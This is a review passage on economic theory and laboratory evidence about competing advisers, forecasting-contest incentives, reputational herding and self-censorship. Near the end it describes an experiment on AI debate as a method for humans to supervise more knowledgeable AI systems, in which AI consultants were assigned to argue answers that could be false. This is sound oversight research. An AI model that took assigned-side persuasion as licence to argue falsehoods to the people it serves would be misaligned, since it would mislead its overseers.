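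Battaglini's main example is the 1977 debate on the Clean Air Act in the US House of Representatives. Environmental groups supplied plenty of information about health and almost none about jobs, and the car industry did the reverse. Each side volunteered facts on the subject where it had most to gain. In the model, the government instead asks each side about the subject where it has nothing to gain. To copy the model, a legislature would have to decide who answers which question.

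Lai, Lim and Wang note that Battaglini's result assumes an unlimited range of possible situations. If budgets cannot be negative, a reported total of 10 and a reported gap of 50 cannot both be right. The government then has to decide which adviser to disbelieve, and an adviser may be able to exploit that decision.

### Advisers who can conceal but not lie

Some evidence, such as a safety record or a trial result, is hard to fake but easy to withhold. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) studies advisers who can withhold such evidence but cannot misstate it. If, whatever the truth is, at least one adviser wants the decision-maker to know it, the only stable outcome is full disclosure. For example, if a factory's emissions are high, its neighbours will publish the measurements, and if they are low, the owner will, so the government does not have to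 work out what either side's silence means.

This supports both rivalry and freedom of expression, since it requires someone on each side who can speak. It also requires that whoever wants the truth known has the evidence, so neighbours who have never measured the emissions cannot expose the factory.

### Paying advocates to search

Finding evidence usually takes effort, and Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, asked whom a decision-maker should hire to do it. In their model, the decision-maker cannot see how hard anyone works and can make pay depend only on the final decision. They concluded that two advocates with opposed interests are better than one unbiased investigator, because the advocates either find more information or cost less.

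Suppose a government will build a railway if it sees only evidence in favour, cancel it if it sees only evidence against, and postpone the decision if it sees both or neither. Searching for either kind of evidence costs an investigator £1,000 of effort and succeeds half the time. Paying for postponements would reward an investigator who did nothing, so the government pays a fee only if it builds or cancels.

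An investigator who searches on one side earns the fee with probability 0.5. One who searches on both sides has the same probability of earning it, because exactly one search must succeed. The second search is as likely to cancel the first finding as to make up for a failed first search, so no fee is large enough to make it worthwhile. An investigator who found evidence on both sides would want to hide one piece.

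Now suppose the government hires one advocate for building and another for cancelling, and pays each only if their side wins. Each wins if their own search succeeds and the other's fails, which has a probability of 0.25. An advocate who doesn't search never wins, so a fee of £4,000 is just enough to make both search. The expected bill is £2,000, which equals the total cost of their effort.

When evidence is rarer, a single investigator will search both sides but charges more. If each search succeeds 30% of the time, the second search raises the chance of earning the fee from 0.30 to 0.42. The fee must be about £8,300 to make that search worthwhile, which brings the expected bill to £3,500. Two advocates would still cost £2,000.

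The argument holds even if the advocates are dishonest or one-sided, as long as each looks for what the other leaves out. *Partisan Advocates*, an article in the *Bulletin of Economic Research*, extends the analysis to contracts that can also reward the information itself, under which partisans are still cheaper to hire than impartial agents. A client who can later check which adviser was right can instead reward accuracy, as forecasting contests do.

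### When competition reduces information

Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, asked whether competition generally brings out more information, and found that it can bring out more or less. In their counterexample, two companies each sell a drug that has a 20% chance of working well for any given patient. Half of the patients always buy whichever drug seems more likely to work. The other half buy that drug only if its chance of working is above 50%. Each company can either publish a full test, which tells every patient whether its own drug would work for them, or publish nothing. The table shows the share of patients who buy from company 1, followed by the share who buy from company 2.

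| | Company 2 publishes nothing | Company 2 publishes its test |
|---|---|---|
| **Company 1 publishes nothing** | 25%, 25% | 40%, 20% |
| **Company 1 publishes its test** | 20%, 40% | 34%, 34% |

If neither company publishes, the cautious half of patients buy nothing and the companies share the other half. If only company 1 publishes, it sells to the 20% of patients for whom its drug works, but all the less cautious patients who learn that it won't work for them buy from company 2. If both publish, the cautious patients also buy whenever at least one drug works for them, so total sales rise to 68% of patients.

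Each company sells more by publishing nothing, both when the other publishes nothing (25% instead of 20%) and when the other publishes its test (40% instead of 34%). So neither publishes, even though both would sell more if both did. Game theorists call this a prisoners' dilemma. If the companies merged, they would publish both tests, and patients would be better informed.

The result changes if each company can also test its competitor's drug. Each would then want to publish the other's results, and full disclosure becomes a stable outcome. Gentzkow and Kamenica's general condition is that each adviser, acting alone, can always add enough to what the others have revealed to reach any more informative result that all of them could achieve together. If this holds, competition cannot reduce information, whatever the advisers want. If colluding advisers would reveal more than competing ones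 do, at least one of them must prefer that outcome, and that adviser would already have brought it about alone. When the condition fails, there is some set of motives for which competition leaves people less informed than collusion would.

For governments, access to data may therefore matter more than the number of advisers. Two departments that each control the only data about their own programmes are in the same position as the drug companies. Rivalry is much safer if both departments can study either programme, or if independent researchers can study both. A researcher who cannot get the data does not help, even if the law lets them say whatever they like.

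The condition only compares competition with collusion, and competing advisers may reveal facts that are different from those colluding advisers would reveal and less relevant to the decision. It also assumes that all advisers reveal their information at once. If they take turns, each may keep quiet for fear of provoking the others into revealing something worse.

Gentzkow and Kamenica apply the same reasoning to two news outlets that can either publish quickly from public sources or check the facts first. In their example, a long delay tends to expose weak reporters, so the outlet loses future readers. If the outlets care little about informing the public, both publish quickly, although they would be better off overall if both checked the facts. Banning early publication removes the advantage of speed, but an outlet that cares only about the size of its readership still has no reason to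 check its facts.

### Costs of speaking and costs of silence

*Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) examines how one adviser's disclosures affect another's. In its model, advisers can hide evidence but cannot forge it. Each adviser draws evidence independently and sometimes has none. If revealing and hiding evidence both have no cost, adding a second adviser does not change what the first one reveals, so the decision-maker gains another source.

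Revealing evidence often costs something, such as legal fees or the loss of a trade secret. Each adviser then reveals less when the other reveals more, even if they are opponents. Suppose an adviser wants a government to believe that a dam is unsafe, and the government initially puts the probability of that at 0.5. The adviser's payoff is the government's final probability, minus 0.36 if the adviser reveals evidence. Advisers have evidence 80% of the time. The evidence is conclusive in 30% of those cases, and otherwise it correctly indicates whether the dam is safe 70% of the time.

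An adviser with moderately strong evidence that the dam is unsafe can raise the government's probability to 0.70 by revealing it, for a payoff of 0.34. If this is the only adviser, silence would lower the probability to 0.31, so revealing the evidence is better. Suppose there is also an opponent who wants the dam to look safe and reveals everything that supports this. The first adviser knows that the dam is probably unsafe, so the opponent will often have nothing to show. The opponent's silence would raise the government's probability again, so the first adviser can expect it to average 0.38 without paying to reveal anything. This is more than 0.34, so keeping quiet is now better. The opponent reasons in the same way, and both end up revealing only conclusive evidence. The government's expected squared error is 0.25 with no advisers, 0.1864 with one and 0.19 with two. The difference between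 one and two is tiny, but it shows that adding an opponent can leave a decision-maker worse informed.

Hiding evidence can be costly too. In January 2015, for example, American regulators fined Honda $70 million for failing to report hundreds of claims of death and injury. In models with such a cost, an adviser who is undecided about hiding something expects other advisers' reports to move the decision-maker towards the truth, which makes hiding it less worthwhile. Each adviser therefore reveals more when the others do, and an additional adviser always helps the decision-maker.

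These results imply that additional experts are most reliably useful where people can speak safely and are penalized for hiding evidence. An official who risks dismissal for publishing a finding faces a cost of disclosure, while legal duties to report and protection for whistleblowers make concealment riskier. But lowering the cost of disclosure does not always help. In the dam example, raising it from 0.36 to 0.38 makes possible an outcome as good as the one with a single adviser.

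Kartik and colleagues prove that opposing advisers who share the same evidence always hide more of it individually than they would alone. Suppose revealing the evidence is free, each adviser has a 50% chance of holding it, and it is equally likely to support any probability from 0 to 1. An adviser who wants the decision-maker's estimate to be high would hide anything below 0.41 when alone, but anything below 0.50 when facing an opponent, because silence from both advisers is less suspicious than silence from one. The decision-maker in this example still sees the evidence more often with two opponents (50% of the time) than with one adviser (29%), since each opponent reveals what the other would hide.

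### Where real advice differs

Most of these models assume that the decision-maker knows each adviser's bias. Suppose the second adviser on hospitals and schools secretly wants to spend 15 more on hospitals and only 5 less on schools. The government still asks that adviser for the total, and now hears 110 instead of 100. It spends 65 on hospitals and 45 on schools, and sees no sign that anything is wrong. Rules that make advisers declare their interests therefore help only if the declarations are accurate. But Kartik and colleagues' main results hold even when nobody knows which way an adviser leans.

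Krishna and Morgan also assume, as does Battaglini, that both advisers know the whole truth. In practice, an epidemiologist and an economist know different parts of it. In *Decentralized Advice*, Feddersen and Gradwohl found that when each adviser holds a separate piece of interdependent information, cheap talk conveys nothing to a single listener but can convey everything when there are several. This may be one reason for expert committees to advise in public, although the result depends on who is listening and what they want.

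Finally, the decision-maker has to reason well. The government in these models knows how much to discount an exaggerated figure and what to conclude when an adviser says nothing. Gentzkow and Kamenica also assume that it can absorb every report without effort, so nobody can hide a good study among many useless ones. Real ministers have limited time, and in Weatherall and colleagues' simulations the propagandist misled policymakers partly because they counted the same results twice. However, people can also learn more than the theory predicts, as decision-makers did in a laboratory test by Minozzi and Woon (2019). The advisers simply exaggerated, and the decision-makers allowed for it fairly well. Adding a second adviser did not help them, whether the two advisers were allies or opponents.

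## Models of forecasting contests, reputation and self-censorship

The advisers in the previous section's models wanted a particular policy. Many forecasters have no such preference and only want to win a prize or look competent. In several models, these forecasters do better by misreporting what they believe, even though an accurate forecast would seem to serve both aims.

### When only the best score wins

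Suppose two economists both believe that a recession has a probability of 0.6. Whoever gets the better Brier score wins a prize, and a coin toss settles ties. If one reports 0.6, the other can report the same and win half the time. Reporting 0.61 is better, because it beats 0.6 whenever the recession happens, which is 60% of the time. The first economist then has a reason to report 0.62, and so on up to 1. Reporting 1 is never worse than any other report, whatever the rival does. If both report 1, each still wins half the time, but their expected Brier score is 0.40, which is worse than the 0.24 they would get by reporting 0.6 or the 0.25 they would get by always reporting 0.5.

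The Brier score encourages honesty when forecasters earn more for a better score, but in a winner-take-all contest they earn nothing for a good score that comes second. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, found that forecasters who care about both their score and beating a rival typically exaggerate their probabilities towards 0 or 1. This makes well-calibrated forecasters look overconfident. A decision-maker who knows how much they exaggerate can correct for it.

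*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) quotes the winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results, who modelled the other entrants' likely submissions as well as the games, then searched for the entry most likely to win a prize. Forecasters may face similar incentives without a formal contest, because the most accurate one gets a disproportionate share of public attention (*Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, 2015).

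Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, modelled a contest to predict a quantity, with a very large number of entrants. Suppose it is common knowledge that economic growth is usually about 2%, and one forecaster's private evidence points to 4%. If the two are equally reliable, the honest forecast is 3%. But rivals' forecasts cluster around 2%, so a winner close to 2% shares the prize with many others. Moving a little above 3% barely reduces the chance of being right, and means sharing the prize with fewer people. When everyone reasons like this, the forecaster reports 3.24%. In general, if private evidence is *r* times as precise as common knowledge, an honest forecaster gives it a weight of *r*/(1 + *r*), and a contestant gives it (√(*r*² + 4*r*) − *r*)/2. In the example, *r* is 1, so the weights are 0.50 and 0.62.

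Exaggeration makes each forecast worse but can make their average better. If growth turns out to be 4%, the private evidence of a large group will average 4%, but their honest forecasts will average only 3%, because everyone has leaned towards the same 2%. The contestants' forecasts will average 3.24%. With these weights, a contestant's expected squared error is about 6% higher than an honest forecaster's, but the expected squared error of a very large group's average is about 42% lower than if everyone had been honest. Witkowski and colleagues cite a similar result from 2013, but add that more sophisticated ways of combining forecasts consistently beat the simple average and can make good use of honest forecasts. So exaggeration is a bigger risk for a government that reads one prizewinner's forecast than for one that averages many.

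### Prizes drawn by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues proved that no contest can give forecasters a strict incentive to be honest if the forecasts and outcomes fully determine the winner. There are only finitely many possible winners but infinitely many possible forecasts, so some lies will cost nothing. They therefore draw the winner by lottery:

1. After the event, give each forecaster a score of 1 minus their Brier score.
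2. Subtract the average score of the other forecasters.
3. Divide the result by the number of forecasters, *n*, and add 1/*n*. This is the forecaster's chance of winning.
4. Draw one winner using these chances, which always add up to 1.

Forecasters cannot change their rivals' scores, so the only way to improve their chances is to improve their own expected score, which means reporting what they believe. Here are the chances in the recession example if one economist is honest and the other claims certainty:

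| | Recession | No recession | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reports 0.6** | 42% | 82% | 58% |
| **Reports 1** | 58% | 18% | 42% |

In the ordinary contest, the exaggerator would have won 60% of the time.

The disadvantage is that luck plays a large part. On a single event, even a perfect forecaster's chance of winning is at most 2/*n*. For contests with many events, Witkowski and colleagues hold one lottery per event and give the prize to whoever wins the most. If the events are independent, and forecasters treat them that way, the best forecaster's chance of getting the prize approaches 1 as the number of events grows, but this can take a very large number of events. Suppose one of 100 forecasters has an average Brier score 0.1 better than everyone else's. This forecaster wins 1.1% of the lotteries, and each of the others wins about 1%. After 1,000 events, the best forecaster can expect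 about eleven wins and each of the others about ten, so at least one of the others will usually have won more.

### Contests with many questions

*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) shows that honesty is not always a forecaster's best strategy under the ordinary contest rules, however many questions there are. It may be the best forecaster who misreports, by being too cautious. Some organisers keep these rules because they believe that honesty is the best strategy in the long run.

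In their example, one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, which is always 0.9 or 0.1, and the others know nothing and say 0.5. If the informed forecaster reports honestly, they beat someone who always says 0.5 only if the likelier outcome occurs on more than 70% of questions. Reporting 0.7 instead of 0.9, and 0.3 instead of 0.1, lowers this threshold to 60%. Over twenty questions against one such rival, this cuts the chance of losing from about 0.7% to 0.02%. The gain is tiny, but the decision-maker now hears 0.7 when the forecaster believes 0.9. The prize still goes to the right person, so a contest can be a good way to find talented forecasters even when it collects bad forecasts from them.

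Monroe and colleagues also found a case where ordinary contests work well. Two forecasters will be approximately honest if they are closely matched and sufficiently unsure about each other's reports and the outcomes. With several strong rivals, each has to beat the best of the others, so Monroe and colleagues expect exaggeration to return. Their results suggest a test for tournament data: when a leaderboard appears, those far ahead should become more cautious and those far behind more extreme. (A prize also gives contestants a reason to keep their reasoning to themselves.)

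### Competition that offsets optimism

Security analysts forecast companies' earnings, usually for brokerage firms that gain business from optimistic forecasts. An analyst who wants to be more accurate than optimistic rivals has a reason to be less optimistic. In *Does Competition Improve Information Quality*, Jin (2024) estimated how strongly analysts respond to each incentive, using American earnings forecasts since 1982. Rewarding relative accuracy cut the errors of individual forecasts by 34% and those of the average forecast by 61%. It also made forecasts about 7% more dispersed, because analysts were still trying to stand out.

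Without the incentive to be optimistic, the reward for relative accuracy would have raised individual errors by only 0.07%. Competition therefore did much more good by correcting a shared bias than harm through exaggeration. However, the harm grew with the number of rivals. Individual forecasts were best with two analysts per company, and the average forecast was best with about ten. These figures come from simulations of a fitted model. Brokerage mergers allow a more direct test because they reduce the number of analysts covering a company.

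### Being wrong in company

Concern for reputation can also make forecasts too similar. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) showed that managers may ignore what they know and copy other managers' investments to protect their reputations. The key assumption is that able people see parts of the same truth while less able people see unrelated noise, as *Reputational Herding* (Moreno de Barreda, 2011) explains. Able people therefore tend to make the same mistakes, and someone who errs along with others can share the blame.

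Suppose two economists each predict either a boom or a recession, which are equally likely. Each economist has a 50% chance of being able. Able economists all see the same evidence, which is right 80% of the time, while the others in effect toss a coin. The first economist predicts a boom. The second has evidence of a recession, and after hearing the first forecast thinks that either outcome is equally likely. If the public takes both forecasts as honest, it will give these probabilities that the second economist is able:

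| Second economist's forecast | Turns out right | Turns out wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Boom (agrees)** | 65% | 46% |
| **Recession (disagrees)** | 53% | 13% |

The second economist averages 56% by copying and 33% by dissenting honestly. An economist who makes the same mistake as others ends up with nearly as good a reputation as one who alone is right. A third or a tenth economist with evidence of a recession faces the same choice, so ten matching forecasts may contain no more information than the first. If able economists made independent mistakes, the second would gain nothing by copying.

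*Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* uses a model of this kind to predict that forecasters herd less when they already have a strong reputation and more when experts' information is highly correlated. It tests the theory by comparing analysts who won awards with runners-up of similar ability.

Forecasters can also drift towards the expected answer when there is nobody to copy. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's second model, the public judges a forecaster's talent from the forecast and the outcome. A forecaster whose evidence points to 4% growth knows that the true figure is probably closer to 3%. If the public expects honesty, a forecast of 3% reveals that the evidence pointed to 4%, which will probably look like a mistake. A forecast of 2.5% implies evidence of 3%, which will probably look better. If the public anticipates this, exact figures lose credibility, and the forecaster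 may be able to convey only that growth will be "high" or "low", as in Crawford and Sobel's model of biased advisers. The wish to look like a good forecaster therefore makes forecasts worse. The forecaster would be honest if the public committed in advance to judging only the size of the error.

### Telling exaggeration from herding

These incentives produce different forecast errors. When contestants forecast 3.24%, growth averages 3%, so forecasts above the norm tend to be too high. When forecasters shade their forecasts to 2.5%, growth again averages 3%, so forecasts above the norm tend to be too low. Honest forecasts show neither pattern. Researchers can therefore test for these incentives by checking whether unusually high forecasts tend to be too high or too low. Honest forecasts also vary less than outcomes, so low variation alone does not show herding, although newspapers sometimes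 take it as a sign.

Ottaviani and Sørensen report that most studies had found overshooting, and that the evidence of exaggeration was strong for company earnings. Others had earlier questioned the statistical significance of the evidence, because forecasters make many of the same errors and so provide fewer independent cases than it seems. Overshooting can also have causes other than a contest. Forecasters who know they are talented may exaggerate to show it, and overconfident forecasters will overshoot even when they report exactly what they believe.

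Anonymous surveys offer another test, since forecasters who cannot be identified have no reputation to protect and no publicity to win. But Ottaviani and Sørensen cite a study of an anonymous American survey whose participants seemed to face much the same incentives as named forecasters, perhaps because they send everyone the same forecasts.

### Lying to seem unbiased

The forecasters in the models discussed so far want to seem talented, but the adviser in *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) wants to seem unbiased. The adviser has the same goals as the decision-maker, but may lie so that the decision-maker will take future advice seriously.

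Suppose a minister is considering whether to relax a safety rule, and relaxing it is equally likely to be right or wrong. An adviser has a study that points to the right answer 75% of the time. The minister thinks there is a 50% chance that the adviser secretly favours industry, in which case the adviser will always recommend relaxing the rule. In fact, the adviser is impartial, and the study supports relaxing it. If the minister expects impartial advisers to be honest, the probability that this adviser is impartial will change as follows:

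| Adviser's recommendation | Relaxing the rule proves right | Relaxing the rule proves wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Relax the rule** | Falls from 50% to 43% | Falls from 50% to 20% |
| **Keep the rule** | Rises to 100% | Rises to 100% |

An adviser who recommends the change loses credibility, even if the advice turns out to be right, because biased advisers recommend it more often. Recommending against the change proves the adviser impartial, even if the advice is bad.

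Honesty still helps the minister make a better decision about this rule. In this example, the adviser does better by lying only if later decisions matter more than about twelve times as much as this one. The minister will then have less trust in a recommendation to keep the rule, because impartial advisers sometimes make it dishonestly. As a result, a lie today does less harm, which makes lying more tempting. Morris proved that if later decisions matter enough, the minister learns nothing from the adviser.

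The minister's loss in this model is the Brier score of the minister's own belief. Without advice, the expected score is 0.25. An adviser whom the minister knew to be impartial would lower it to 0.188. An honest adviser under suspicion lowers it only to 0.229, so suspicion alone removes two-thirds of the value of the advice, and self-censorship can remove the rest.

Legal protection for speech would not solve this problem, because nobody punishes the adviser. The minister draws a reasonable conclusion from what the adviser says. The minister would not necessarily gain by ignoring reputations, because concern for reputation sometimes makes biased advisers give better advice, and it helps the minister learn whom to trust. Morris found that these benefits can outweigh the harm. *Good Lies* (2019) uses a related model to show that some lying may help a decision-maker who cares enough about future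 choices, if the lies come mainly from biased experts and so expose them.

Morris's result depends on the kind of advice and on what advisers are suspected of. Reputation can support honesty if advisers can later prove what their evidence showed, so self-censorship should mainly affect judgements that others cannot verify. It should also push advice only away from what a biased adviser would say, and affect minor questions more than major ones. Advisers about to retire should be franker, since they have no future influence to protect. Advisers who make an unwelcome recommendation should lose influence even when they turn out to be right. Researchers could check this in the records of advisory committees.

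### Private doubts and public agreement

In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran studied a broader kind of self-censorship that he called preference falsification, in which social pressure leads people to profess views they do not hold. Unlike Morris's adviser, who worries about one listener's opinion, Kuran's citizens worry about what everyone else will do to them, and speaking out becomes safer as more people do it.

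Suppose ten experts all privately doubt an official forecast. One will say so regardless. Two will speak only if at least two others already have, and the remaining seven need progressively more people to speak first, from three for the least cautious to nine for the most. Only one expert dissents, so the public sees a consensus of nine to one. If one of the experts who needed two others becomes slightly braver and needs only one, that expert speaks, which is enough for the next, and soon all ten have dissented, even though nobody's private opinion has changed and no new evidence has appeared.

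Kuran used this reasoning to explain why the collapse of communist governments in Eastern Europe in 1989 surprised almost everyone. He also argued that preference falsification eventually changes what people privately believe, because they stop hearing the arguments that others keep to themselves. This resembles Mill's warning that people forget the reasons for a belief that nobody contests.

Applied to expert advice, the model predicts that experts will answer the same question differently in public than they do anonymously. Researchers can measure this gap with secret ballots or surveys that hide who said what. The model also predicts that apparent consensus will sometimes collapse suddenly after a small event. The timing of a collapse is very hard to predict because it depends on how much support each person needs before speaking, and people have good reason to hide that.

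## Laboratory experiments on rival advisers, debate and dissent

The models in the last two sections predict what advisers with particular motives would do if everyone reasoned correctly. Experimenters can test these predictions by paying people to play the advisers and the listener. Because the experimenters know the right answer in every round, they can also measure separately how much the advisers revealed and how much of that the listener used.

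### Advisers who can slant evidence but not lie

Wu and Ye (2021), in *Competition in Persuasion: An Experiment*, recruited 197 undergraduates at the University of Arizona for 30 rounds of a guessing game. A computer draws a ball from a box of three red and seven blue balls, and a decision-maker earns money for guessing its colour. An adviser earns money only if the guess is red. The adviser doesn't see the ball but chooses an accurate test, a slanted test or no test, and both players see any result. The accurate test always shows the right colour, while the slanted test is right about every red ball but shows a blue ball as red one time in five.

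The slanted test reports red 44% of the time, compared with 30% for the accurate test. When the slanted test reports red, it is still right 68% of the time, so the decision-maker should follow the report. Lone advisers chose the slanted test in 66% of rounds.

Other sessions added a second adviser, who earned money only if the decision-maker guessed blue. This adviser saw the first result and could then add a test slanted towards blue, which was enough to cancel a slanted red report. In theory, this threat should make the first adviser switch to the accurate test. First advisers used the slanted test 18 percentage points less often, but it was still their most common choice. Their rivals and the decision-makers made enough mistakes that the slanted test earned first advisers about as much as the accurate one.

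Decision-makers still did better with two advisers, guessing correctly 93% of the time, compared with 86% with one. Perfect use of the test results would have made them right 95.6% of the time with two advisers and 87.9% with one, so they came close to the best possible accuracy. Wu and Ye attribute 73% of the extra information to the second adviser's own tests and 27% to better behaviour by the first. In Koppl's theory, rivalry works largely because each expert anticipates what the other will say. In this experiment, that effect was fairly small, and most of the benefit came from having another source.

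### Advisers who can exaggerate

When advisers can say anything, the benefit of a second one seems to depend on the question. Lai, Lim and Wang (2015), in *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, tested Battaglini's idea that a decision-maker can trust different advisers on different parts of a question. The 492 participants, students at National Taiwan University, each played 50 rounds. In every round, the correct choice combined left or right with up or down. The advisers knew the correct choice but preferred a different one. One adviser usually had an interest in being honest about left or right, and the other about up or down.

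In the last 30 rounds, decision-makers chose correctly 39% of the time with one adviser and 48% with two, compared with 25% for guessing. In an easier version, where each adviser's interests always matched the decision-maker's on one part of the question, a second adviser raised accuracy from 45% to 73%.

Decision-makers were partly to blame for the poorer result in the harder version. Suppose the first adviser, who can be trusted on left and right, recommends "right, up", and the second, who can be trusted on up and down, recommends "left, down". A decision-maker who trusts each adviser only on their own subject will choose "right, down". In the easier version, 80% of choices followed this rule. In the harder one, only 52% did, and 33% were exactly what the first adviser had recommended, so self-serving advice worked often enough to be worth trying.

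Lai and colleagues then allowed one adviser to say only "left" or "right" and the other only "up" or "down". The share of correct choices in the harder version rose from 48% to 84%. These limits removed the contradictory messages that had confused decision-makers, and they helped far more than adding the second adviser had. However, whoever sets the limits has to know each adviser's interests.

Vespa and Wilson (2016), in *Communication with multiple senders*, used a similar game in which the right answer was a direction, in whole degrees, on each of two dials, giving 129,600 possible answers. Two advisers saw both directions and made recommendations, and the decision-maker knew which way each adviser was biased. In the simplest version, each adviser was unbiased about one dial and wanted the decision-maker to be 60° off on the other. Just under a quarter of the decisions were exactly right,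 and many more were close.

In the hardest version, both advisers leaned by 45° on each dial, in opposite directions on the first and in the same direction on the second. A clever decision-maker could still work out the truth. Suppose the right directions are 100° and 200°. One adviser exaggerates by 30° and says 70° and 230°, while the other exaggerates by 50° and says 150° and 250°. The gap between their answers is 80° on the first dial, which is the sum of the exaggerations, and 20° on the second, which is the difference. The exaggerations must therefore be 30° and 50°, and removing them gives 100° and 200°.

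Most advisers did exaggerate in roughly this way, so their messages contained the answer. But decision-makers treated the dials as unrelated problems and never used what they learned from one to interpret the other. They handled each dial sensibly on its own. When the advisers leaned in opposite directions, they averaged the advice, and when both leaned the same way, they took the less exaggerated figure and reduced it a little. A minister who hears the same two lobbies on spending and on regulation may make the same mistake.

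Rivalry has done worse when the question is about a single quantity. Minozzi and Woon (2019), in *The limited value of a second opinion*, had advisers speak in turn and varied their number, the size of their biases and whether they were biased in the same direction. A second adviser did not help, perhaps because decision-makers already learned so much from the first that the second had little to add.

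In *Welfare and competition in expert advice markets*, Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari (2024) had advisers pay to lie. A computer drew a number between −100 and 100, and a decision-maker had to guess whether it was positive or negative. One adviser always wanted the guess to be "positive" and the other "negative". Both knew the number and paid a fee proportional to the size of any lie. When both could report, decisions were no better than with one adviser. Each adviser spent about as much on lies as a lone adviser did, so total spending roughly doubled, but each persuaded the decision-maker less often. In real life, the equivalent spending might go on lobbyists and commissioned studies.

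Albertazzi and colleagues mention another experiment on a single quantity, this time with simultaneous reports, that found no benefit from a second adviser. In Minozzi and Woon's *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (2016), two advisers with secret biases also reported simultaneously, but Albertazzi and colleagues describe the outcome as close to full disclosure. The advisers' exaggeration grew over time, however, so it isn't clear that the result would have lasted.

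| Experiment | What advisers could do | One adviser | Two advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Ye | Choose a slanted test, but not lie | 86% correct | 93% correct |
| Lai and colleagues, harder version | Say anything about a two-part question | 39% correct | 48% correct |
| Lai and colleagues, easier version | Say anything about a two-part question | 45% correct | 73% correct |
| Minozzi and Woon (2019) | Say anything about one quantity | No difference | No difference |
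| Albertazzi and colleagues | Lie about one quantity, for a fee | No difference | No difference |

### Two debaters or one consultant

The advisers in these games could only send a test result, a number or a direction, whereas real experts also give reasons and criticize each other's reasoning. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) examined whether such arguments help people who know little about the subject. They wanted to know how people might supervise AI systems that know more than they do, but a minister listening to scientists has much the same problem.

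The experiment used AI systems as the experts and people recruited online as the judges, and the analysis covered 507 judgements. Each question was about one of ten scientific or technological developments, such as supersonic flight or mirror-image molecules, and had one true and one false answer. For example, a judge might have to decide whether the United States restricted an existing market for supersonic flight in the 1970s or merely did exploratory research. Judges first chose an answer and stated their confidence. Some then read a debate in which two copies of the same AI model defended opposite answers, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. Others questioned a single AI consultant that argued for one answer, which could be true or false. The judges then answered again.

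| | Judges | Correct before | Correct after | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Debate** | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 | Rose from 58% to 68% |
| **One consultant** | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 | 18 | Rose from 57% to 73% |

The consultant changed more minds than the debaters did, but about as often for the worse as for the better. People who heard only the consultant gained the most confidence, without becoming more accurate. The improvement after debate was statistically significant (*p* = 0.028). Of the 23 switches after debate, 19 were from wrong to right, whereas only about 13 or 14 would have been if right and wrong judges had been equally likely to switch.

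This result has limitations. Judges who read a debate were still wrong more than 40% of the time. Their final score was only nine points above that of the consultant's audience, a gap that could easily be due to chance in groups this small. The case for debate therefore rests on how much each group's accuracy changed. Before taking part in a discussion, two other groups also read debates on the question they had to answer. Their accuracy rose by 11 and 4 points, but neither increase was statistically significant. Across all three groups, the 324 judges went from 48% to 59% correct, a smaller gain than the headline figure.

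The comparison also puts the consultant at a disadvantage, because the researchers told the consultant which side to take. A government's only scientific adviser usually believes the advice they give and is right more often than chance. The experiment shows what can happen when a sole expert is mistaken or dishonest and the listener can't tell, but not how often that happens.

A debate might also teach people about the subject beyond the question debated. In a test of this, 89 other judges read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. Before the debate, 50.6% of them answered the original question correctly. Afterwards, 58.4% answered the new one correctly, which was not significantly better than guessing. The result is consistent with either a useful benefit or none.

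Earlier experiments with human judges also had mixed results. According to Carro and colleagues, short debates did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions, but debate worked better than a single consultant when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. This makes sense, because debaters who know no more than the judge have little to teach. The second result is mildly encouraging for expert advice, where the experts know more than the people they advise.

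Carro and colleagues also used weaker AI models as judges, with mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79% after debate and from 84% to 77% after it heard a consultant. Many of these models had probably already learned the facts in training, so debate had more room to lower their accuracy than to raise it.

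Some of the AI judges then discussed the debate in panels. The researchers had instructed each judge to start from either a true or a false general belief about the topic, so they could see who gave way to whom:

| Panel | Correct minority judges who gave way | Wrong minority judges who gave way |
|---|---|---|
| **Three copies of one model** | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| **Seven copies of one model** | 16.5% | 8.6% |
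| **Three varied judges** | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| **Seven varied judges** | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In the uniform panels, minority judges who were right gave way more often than those who were wrong, although those who were right were more confident. In the varied panels, minority judges who were wrong gave way more often. The effect of variety was statistically clear in panels of seven but not in panels of three. The varied judges differed in both their underlying model and the personality they had to adopt, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. Requiring a uniform panel of three to agree lowered its accuracy from 49% to 44%.

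### Sincere and assigned dissent

People give way to majorities as well. Solomon Asch (1955), in *Opinions and Social Pressure*, asked people to match lines by length after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. Participants went along with the actors 37% of the time, though they almost never made mistakes when alone. When one actor gave the right answer, participants made only about a quarter as many errors. So one dissenter can make it much easier for others to say what they see.

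If nobody in a group will speak up, its leader can appoint a critic, as governments do with red teams. Management researchers have tested two versions of this. In devil's advocacy, someone attacks the proposed plan without having to offer another. In dialectical inquiry, some members build a rival plan on opposite assumptions, and the group then debates the two. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986), in *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making*, compared both methods with an ordinary search for consensus, using small groups of MBA students who analysed a business case. Both methods produced better recommendations and assumptions than consensus did. Dialectical inquiry produced better assumptions than devil's advocacy, but its recommendations were no better.

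Members of the consensus groups, however, were happier, accepted the group's decision more readily and were more eager to work together again. That could matter in a government, where the people who lost the argument often have to carry out the policy.

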